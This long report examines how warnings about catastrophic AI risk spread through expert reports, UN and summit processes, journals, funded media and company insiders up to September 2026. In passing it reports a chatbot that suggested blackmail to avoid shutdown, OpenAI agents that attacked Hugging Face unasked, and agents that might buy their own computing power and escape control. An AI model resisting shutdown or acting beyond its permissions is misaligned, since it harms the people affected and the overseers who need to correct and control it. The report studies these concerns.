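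More independence hasn't always produced blunter language. Bengio and the other contributors wrote in 2025 that they still disagreed about questions "minor and major". A text that both Kapoor and Hinton can sign will probably contain a lot of hedging, even without diplomats negotiating the wording. The IPCC has the advantage of a fixed scale, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. It can use one because it has long temperature records and tested climate models. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems escaping control, so a similar scale in Bengio's report would mostly record the writers' intuitions.

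### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lies between these two models. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied, António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer.

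| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists | Governments nominate; an elected bureau selects | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers | The secretary-general proposes; the General Assembly appoints |
| Who controls the summary | Governments, line by line, with the authors | The writers | The panel |
| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military |
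| How often | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |

Governments vote on who sits on the panel but not on what it writes. That vote gives the panel a better claim than Bengio's team to represent the whole world, including countries with no large AI company. The panel's mandate is also much wider, so catastrophic risk has to share space with AI's benefits, its effects on jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries. The mandate excludes autonomous weapons.

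The Assembly asked for an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It wanted the first one in time for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, so the members had less than five months from their appointment to write it. Bengio's team usually has about a year and a permanent staff.

The two bodies have already affected each other. Bengio said his team narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable systems, partly so that it would complement the UN panel. The second edition dropped the first's chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Loss of control took up about 10 of the 95 pages on risks in 2025 and 8 of 51 in 2026, so its share grew from roughly a tenth to a sixth.

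### What happened to the word "safety"

The summits, by contrast, moved away from focusing on safety alone. Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit, but the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 made innovation and inclusion equal goals alongside safety. Seoul also produced the most concrete promise of the series. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily.

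France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi a year later. Its organisers divided the work into seven themes, including "safe and trusted AI".

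The ministers' forewords to Bengio's report show the same change. In January 2025 the French and British ministers used "safety" or "safely" six times on one page and promised that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". In February 2026 the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about trust, prosperity and growth. He used "safety" only in the report's title and did not mention risk. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety a critical priority and mentioned thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but he also tied safety to inclusion, open models and fair access to computing power, which are mainly about who benefits from AI.

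The scientists expressed more concern in their chapter on loss of control in the same year that the politicians introducing the report became more optimistic. This doesn't show that governments privately stopped worrying, because forewords are promotional and ministers change. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute by then but kept it running.

### The objection about present harms

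Many people had disliked the Bletchley agenda from the start. The blog Crooked Timber objects that the summit focused on an existential risk "hundreds of years from now" and ignored harms that had already happened. Its examples are AI errors that had lost people their state benefits and mistranslated testimony that had led officials to refuse refugees asylum. Over 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter, and said that big technology companies had too much influence on the event. In a speech in London that week, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cancels his health insurance.

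The British government, which organised the summit, replied in its introduction that it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, and thought existing international forums and national governments should deal with them. The declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

The declaration was about the most advanced models of the time and those soon to come, and it covered cyberattacks and other misuse as well as loss of control, so "hundreds of years" clearly misdescribes what worried the organisers. The complaint about priorities is stronger. Splitting the issues between forums is only fair if the other forums get similar attention, and none of them brought company heads and world leaders together for two days to discuss wrongly refused benefits. The evidence for present harms was also much better, since the people affected could testify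 to them.

Governments can correct a faulty benefits system after it has done damage, but they might not get that chance with an AI that escapes control. How much attention this risk deserves depends on its probability, which experts dispute.

The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes the Nobel peace laureate Juan Manuel Santos, later demanded that governments broaden AI safety to cover AI's social, political and economic impact, with an essential role for the UN. The Paris and New Delhi summits did broaden the scope, but critics of Bletchley may not have got what they wanted, because much of the time went to investment and adoption, which can make present harms more common.

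### The mathematicians' appeal to the Royal Society

National academies could also speak for science on AI risk, but they had mostly treated AI as a research tool. The Royal Society and National Academy of Sciences' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025) described the start of a "transformative era" for science. In May 2026, the Royal Society's president, Paul Nurse, joined Demis Hassabis, a fellow of the Society and the head of Google DeepMind, to discuss how scientists could get the best out of AI. The Society advertised the discussion in *The Future of Science with AI* (2026).

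On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it means for humanity. According to Kovalenko (2026), they wanted the Society to publicly recognise an emergency and use its authority to persuade the government and the media. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*, 2026).

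The mathematicians' main evidence came from their own subject. They wrote that in three months the best models had gone from the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of research. Ben Green, an Oxford mathematician, argued in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) that this allowed them to answer people who dismiss the danger as company hype, since mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company whose model produced it.

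To protect that independence, the letter was open only to people without significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who published Green's appeal on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. The rule made it harder to accuse the signers of bias, but it excluded some of the mathematicians who knew the systems best.

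The letter is good evidence that AI's abilities were growing very fast, but much weaker evidence for the other two conditions for loss of control: that an AI would turn its abilities against people, and that companies would give it the opportunity. An expert on number theory has no special insight into either. The signers also cited AI executives' warnings of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, so their view of the size of the risk came partly from the people they wanted to be independent of.

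The Society's most visible next step was a conference on 29 October, which about 300 people attended at its London headquarters and more than 700 watched online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that this was the response the signers had in mind. Another 500 mathematicians had endorsed their letter by then. Green himself organised the conference with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, so it was not simply a way for officials to put the signers off. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that he opened it by saying that mathematics could have a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat".

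The meeting was mainly about threats to mathematics. The Society published a summary on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, quotes the Society's description of the meeting. The subjects were discovery, proof checking, human understanding, publishing, recognition and the prospects of young researchers. The description does not mention an emergency or a danger to humanity.

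An academy has reasons to move slowly, since it speaks for fellows in every science, most of whom had not signed, and a false alarm would damage its reputation. The Royal Society had also commented on drafts of both editions of Bengio's report, and so had already contributed to a more cautious official account. King Charles moved faster, and that same week he warned AI leaders at a meeting in Scotland about existential dangers and asked them to keep the technology under human control (Stan, 2026, *We will not lose control of our destiny*), but they made no commitments.

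## What journals, newspapers and books admitted

The journal Nature has published several editorials about AI. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reports that in 2016 Nature defended Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking after a think tank mocked them as Luddites for warning about AI, and that it called their concerns "legitimate". In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, Nature told people to stop talking about doomsday.

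### Two leading journals

Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made two objections to describing AI as all-powerful. The first was that it encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". A panel of AI scientists had drawn such a boundary in 2009 to exclude futurists. Kak objected that the people now counted as experts included those who talked about extinction.

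Neither objection has much to do with whether the danger is real, since even a true warning can start an arms race. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized the editorial for dismissing the risk "without engagement", although the blogger had little sympathy for the "doomsters" either.

The philosopher Huw Price replied at greater length in a Royal Society journal. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets warned that the seals could fail in cold weather, but their managers, under pressure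 from NASA, overruled them. Commercial flights have roughly one serious accident in 10 million, which Price takes as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species. Anyone who dismisses the risk from AI therefore has to be extremely confident, and Price doubted that Nature's editors had the expertise for that.

Price argues that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, so a rule like this can apply to AI without forbidding everything that carries some imaginable chance of catastrophe. Experts do give such probabilities, though small percentages in expert surveys are hard to interpret. The rule also doesn't settle how much space an editor should give a possible extinction compared with harms that are already happening. Price wanted researchers and regulators to deal with both.

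The journal Science published differing views on AI safety. In 2023 Lazar and Nelson, a philosopher and a sociologist, wrote there that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and had to take account of society as well as technology. In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton and others warned in a Science paper, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. According to the University of Oxford (2024), they wanted rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to require licences for exceptionally capable systems or halt their development.

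A journal that prints such a paper vouches only that the argument is worth reading, but the paper can gain authority as people cite it. Oxford issued its press release for the paper in the week of the Seoul summit, when reporters needed material on AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) cites the paper as its first reference, to support a sentence about AI eluding human control. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness*, a fairly marginal article, calls an earlier version "the consensus paper", although many experts disagree with it.

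Famous co-authors help too. A photo caption in Fortune's *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) described a 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion as Hinton's, though it also named Alan Chan as the lead co-author. Testimony can work in much the same way, because legislators rarely have time to check a witness's argument but recognise the name of a leading journal. The transcript then becomes an official document that others can cite.

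Nature's later editorials used the word "safety" more favourably. In 2025 it urged governments to join a global AI body that China had proposed, and said that AI models can "fail in unpredictable ways", according to Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*. At the start of 2026, its editorial *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026) opened with a count of new AI laws, at least 30 worldwide in 2023 and another 40 in 2024, and noted that the US federal government was cancelling its own work on AI policy. The change is smaller than the titles suggest, because the 2023 editorial had also called for action on "actual risks", and someone who agreed with it could support international rules without worrying about extinction.

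### What reviewers let through

Peer review does not guarantee careful reasoning about a danger nobody has seen. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, they had 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

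Bareis and colleagues were unimpressed by the papers. Many assume that AI will become conscious or self-aware without explaining how. Others calculate probabilities for events that have no precedent. One paper gives a 5 per cent chance of AGI within a few years, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures create an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn authors into "experts" who seem able to calculate the future. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, data centres and politics that AI depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad is an exception, and argues that physical limits and falling research productivity make runaway growth unlikely.

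The complaint about consciousness applies more to weak papers than to the main argument. An AI system could work against its overseers without any inner experience, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list consciousness among its conditions for loss of control. The complaint about chips and investment is more serious because anyone who predicts a date needs to consider what could cause delays. Price takes almost the opposite view on probabilities, arguing that people managing risks often have only imprecise expert judgments and must still choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. A rough range with reasons would meet most of both concerns, unlike a single figure for 2100.

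The review covers only English-language papers from the two databases, and the reviewers acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Their search came before many of the experiments that raised the level of concern in official reports. Some of their political analysis is odd. They say that JD Vance's ties to technology investors helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking, but Vance had pointedly set safety aside at the Paris summit. They seem to treat people who want to build AI faster and people who fear it as one movement.

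### What newspapers printed

Little evidence exists on how much news coverage deals with catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often matches the themes of existential risk, but headlines from one country can't establish the share for the press as a whole. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American discussion of AI into four narratives (Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy). These categories help readers compare the narratives but don't measure how common each one is. People who say that newspapers are full of doomsday, or that they ignore it, are mostly relying on what they happen to have read.

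According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists have complained that reporters invite "spotlight-seeking luminaries" to monopolise the discussion. But Price notes that a July 2023 Washington Post article on how elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse" also quoted critics, who thought the claims sounded closer to religion than research.

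By 2025 and 2026, well-known publications were giving a lot of space to people worried about catastrophic AI risk. MIT Technology Review ran interviews with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others in a package about correcting AI hype, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. In TIME, Geoffrey Irving, who heads an alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50 per cent (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). TIME labelled the piece as opinion, so publishing it did not mean endorsing his estimate.

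Other editors staged debates. The news site Zeteo published *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) and promised a reply the next day from Paris Marx, a technology critic who doubts the warnings. The British magazine Prospect printed a dissent, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), which says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Pairing essays is fair to both writers, but it may lead readers to think that experts divide evenly, when the surveys suggest that most are somewhere between the two positions.

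Journalists can also make a warning stronger than its author intended. Morris argues that coverage of the 2023 statement implied that extinction might be near, when some signers meant only that the risk was not zero. Morris's example, a New York Times article, is not very convincing, because its headline mentions a "risk of extinction" but no date.

Two articles from September 2026 are clearer cases. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which is not the same as extinction. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano says that "most people could die" if companies build superintelligence without better alignment and then lose control of it. The headline leaves out both conditions and refers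 to extinction, although Christiano said "most people", not everyone.

The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro worried about what happens when people repeat such a warning as a deadline. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that a forecast of extinction by 2030 needs separate arguments that dangerous abilities will arrive by then, that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail, and that everyone will die as a result.

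The public also reads probability estimates differently from the researchers who give them. Axios observes that a researcher who gives a 10 per cent chance of doom may mainly be expressing great uncertainty, but that almost nobody would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The public's reading may be the more sensible one, because nobody would let an aircraft fly if its engineers were that uncertain about its safety.

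### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Nature's editorial, the ethicists and Morris all raise the concern that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harms AI is already causing. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied that people can discuss both. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

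One group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Real headlines were rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

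The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with the control group. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of things they tested.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (unclear) |
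| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the third study, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

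The only result that supports the distraction claim is the second study's fall of 0.42 points, which only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third study, run partly to check such results, found a small rise instead. Weighted equally, the two studies average a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. A small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least in the minutes after someone reads five headlines. The experiments didn't measure the effect of months of such coverage.

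The larger problem is that the distraction claim is often about institutions, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what newspapers put on their front pages, what legislators work on or how governments and foundations spend their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers could count hearings, grants and new laws on present harms before and after the warnings of 2023, and compare countries where the warnings got more or less attention.

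The summits offer a rough test of whether less attention to existential risk means more attention to present harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* approves of policymakers' move away from existential risk in Paris in 2025, arguing that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent. But much of the time this freed went to investment and adoption rather than present harms.

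### Reaching readers without a journal

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published "AI 2027" on its own website. The story, co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how AI companies might automate their own research within a few years. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), a magazine article, calls it "adorned with academic ornamentation", with data, appendices and long footnotes, and suggests that this made it harder to dismiss than an open letter.

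Bengio recommended "AI 2027" to readers, while warning that nobody has a crystal ball. Vice-President Vance said he had read it, which is not an endorsement, but most journal papers get less attention from a vice-president.

The group's next essay went first to the news outlet Axios, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* describes the essay's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal in which the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies would share nearly everything except their models' weights so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

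Yudkowsky and Soares went to a commercial publisher, which mainly has to judge whether a book will sell. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, became a New York Times bestseller and carried praise from the actor Stephen Fry and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Both men can vouch for the book as readable and important, but they have no special knowledge of AI. Morris describes it as relying on thought experiments and putting the probability of doom at nearly 100 per cent, far above what most researchers say in surveys. Soares told the magazine in 2025 that he was by then much more focused on raising awareness than on research.

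### Paying for videos and journalism

Other campaigners paid people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* gives figures for ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of Hank Green's science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder also published an opinion piece in TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026).

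The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported experienced video makers. It required 60 per cent of what they made during the programme to be about AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as extinction.

This money buys attention for a subject, but not necessarily agreement. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", and he had also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. If the same few organisations pay for several presenters' videos about AI danger, a viewer who follows those presenters and hears from them all within a month may reasonably but wrongly conclude that they each became worried independently.

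Competition for viewers also distorts coverage. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail further down in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. He had reason to make that change without any donor asking for it, and commercial newspapers have a similar incentive when they write headlines.

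One objection to donor-funded journalism is that donors influence which subjects get covered. A foundation that leaves the writing entirely to reporters can still decide to fund three of them to cover rogue AI and none to cover wrongly refused benefits. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps had polarised the field, and that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Sacks has his own political action committee, and others backed by Meta and OpenAI also spend heavily to limit regulation.

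The usual safeguards against funder influence are to disclose who paid and to keep funders out of editorial decisions. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund, published a long article attacking the insularity of the field its funder supports, so the money doesn't rule out criticism. But many people who want AI safety to succeed would agree with that article. Such an outlet would show more independence if it also commissioned writers who think the whole concern is mistaken.

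Commercial newspapers need safeguards too. The Inquirer's article discloses that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias in the story they are reading, but they can't learn from it which stories went unreported because nobody paid for them.

Spending on awareness has not yet made extinction the public's main concern about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, presumably hoped for a different result, but found that people ranked extinction lowest, after lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

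## Why company insiders kept quiet, and what changed in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within hours, colleagues still at the company agreed with him under their own names. They were mostly describing beliefs they already held, and some company leaders had been warning of catastrophe since 2023. But employees had reasons to keep quiet and had rarely said it so bluntly.

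### What speaking could cost

An employee of a frontier AI company who wanted to warn the public had several things to lose:

- Pay. An employer may dismiss someone who criticises it, and few other jobs let a safety researcher study the newest models.
- Equity. Employees receive part of their pay in shares, which become fully theirs ("vest") only after they have worked for a set time.
- Confidentiality. Contracts forbid employees to share company information, and some exit agreements have also forbidden criticism.
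- Publication review. Company staff decide whether a researcher's paper can appear.
- Looking foolish. Talk of human extinction can make a serious engineer sound like a crank.

Coxon gave up equity in Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been there for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

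Publication review is harder to see from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote "AI 2027", told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. The economist Tom Cunningham, who left the company in September 2025, mentioned in his farewell message a tension between "rigorous analysis" and acting as an informal promoter of OpenAI (TechBriefly, 2026). Another former employee made a similar complaint to Transformer.

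Such a review can mislead outsiders even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose researchers produce ten reassuring findings and ten alarming ones of equal quality, and reviewers approve all the reassuring ones but only half of the alarming ones. Readers see twice as many reassuring findings as alarming ones. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real proportions, and the evidence comes from a few people who left unhappy. Companies also have good reasons to review papers, such as keeping attack methods and trade secrets private.

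In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises.

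When a promise of this kind is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who says nothing has no complaint or has agreed not to make one. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 but did not publicly confirm that he had signed the standard agreement until 2026, when someone asked him after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He disputes some accounts of what the agreement required.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked companies to:

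- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. On the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026, only 24 per cent of signers withheld their names. This suggests that speaking out had become less risky, but only the 2024 signers were criticising their employers.

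Geoffrey Hinton had much less to lose when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75 and already famous, and he said that Google had acted responsibly, but he resigned so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how his words would affect the company. Reporters tend to treat a famous employee's opinions as news about the employer, so an employee can feel unable to speak freely even when no threat or contract prevents it. Resigning removes that problem but also ends the person's access to unreleased systems, so they gradually become less well informed.

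### Private beliefs and public thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent their beliefs in public because of the social consequences they expect. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how people weigh the discomfort of hiding their views against the consequences of expressing them. Others see only what they say, so a common belief can look rare. Kuran used the idea to explain why Eastern Europe's 1989 revolutions surprised almost everyone, including many participants.

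The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how such a situation can change suddenly. In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to speaking out.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. That one speaker is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

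If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with a threshold of 0 would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of speakers would fall from 100 to one. An observer might conclude that one group was brave and the other timid, even though the two are almost identical.

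A small change in thresholds can also start a cascade. Suppose an alarming event lowers everyone's threshold by one in the group where only one person spoke. The two people who needed two speakers now need only one, so they speak, and the rest of the 100 follow. New evidence and a cascade can therefore both be part of the explanation, because evidence can lower thresholds slightly even when the evidence alone wouldn't make anyone speak.

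Kuran's account does not fit AI companies perfectly. According to the 2025 interviews, employees already discussed such fears openly at work, so unlike citizens under a dictatorship, they presumably had a fair idea of what their colleagues believed. They were probably less sure how the public or their managers would react if they said the same things on the record.

Granovetter's model has a different weakness. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so almost any burst of public statements will fit some set of thresholds afterwards. A cascade is a more convincing explanation if later speakers refer to earlier ones and there is evidence that they held the belief before they spoke.

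### The order of events

OpenAI's leaders were issuing warnings before Coxon resigned. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", three days later. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, who worked on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control. He wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

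Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers at the companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

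His argument was more moderate than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company in a race would eventually do so.

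Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by people who agreed with him. The times on four of them show how the response developed:

| Time after Coxon's post | Who | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 23 minutes | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | Coxon was right; the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10% |
| 4 hours 38 minutes | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Unsure about literal extinction, but the pace is "frankly terrifying" |
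| 16 hours 11 minutes | Anna Wang, Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is common among colleagues |
| 21 hours 20 minutes | Drake Thomas, Anthropic | Staff are scared and this is not marketing |

Hubinger's post was the most important of these. He was still at the company and responsible for the work in question, and he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. When Zeteo published its collection, his post had 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for the Coxon post he was confirming. The Next Web stresses that the 10 per cent figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers give far lower figures.

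Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. That may be because they knew more about the company's plans, or because the people who had worried longest had risen furthest. This was his impression, and nobody has published a survey of staff by rank.

The record only partly supports Coxon's claim that executives soften their language. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Amodei publicly put the chance of catastrophic consequences at 25 per cent in September 2025, well above Hubinger's minimum, so he was hardly hiding his fear. But the newspaper lists severe job disruption among those consequences, along with misuse and loss of human control, and someone who heard "25 per cent" could easily have pictured mass unemployment. Choosing a broad word for a frightening belief is much milder than the preference falsification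 Kuran describes, but it can leave the public with a similar misunderstanding.

Christiano published his warning the same week, in a statement explaining why he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company. He thought a rapid acceleration in AI could cause an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the overall risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, but cautioned that the numbers did not come from a precise model. Some people in the safety community worried that a director would have to speak less bluntly than an independent researcher.

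*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on Saturday 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing the rate at which AI becomes more capable. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

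He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
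3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

"Pacing" in this plan means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei also argued that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed.

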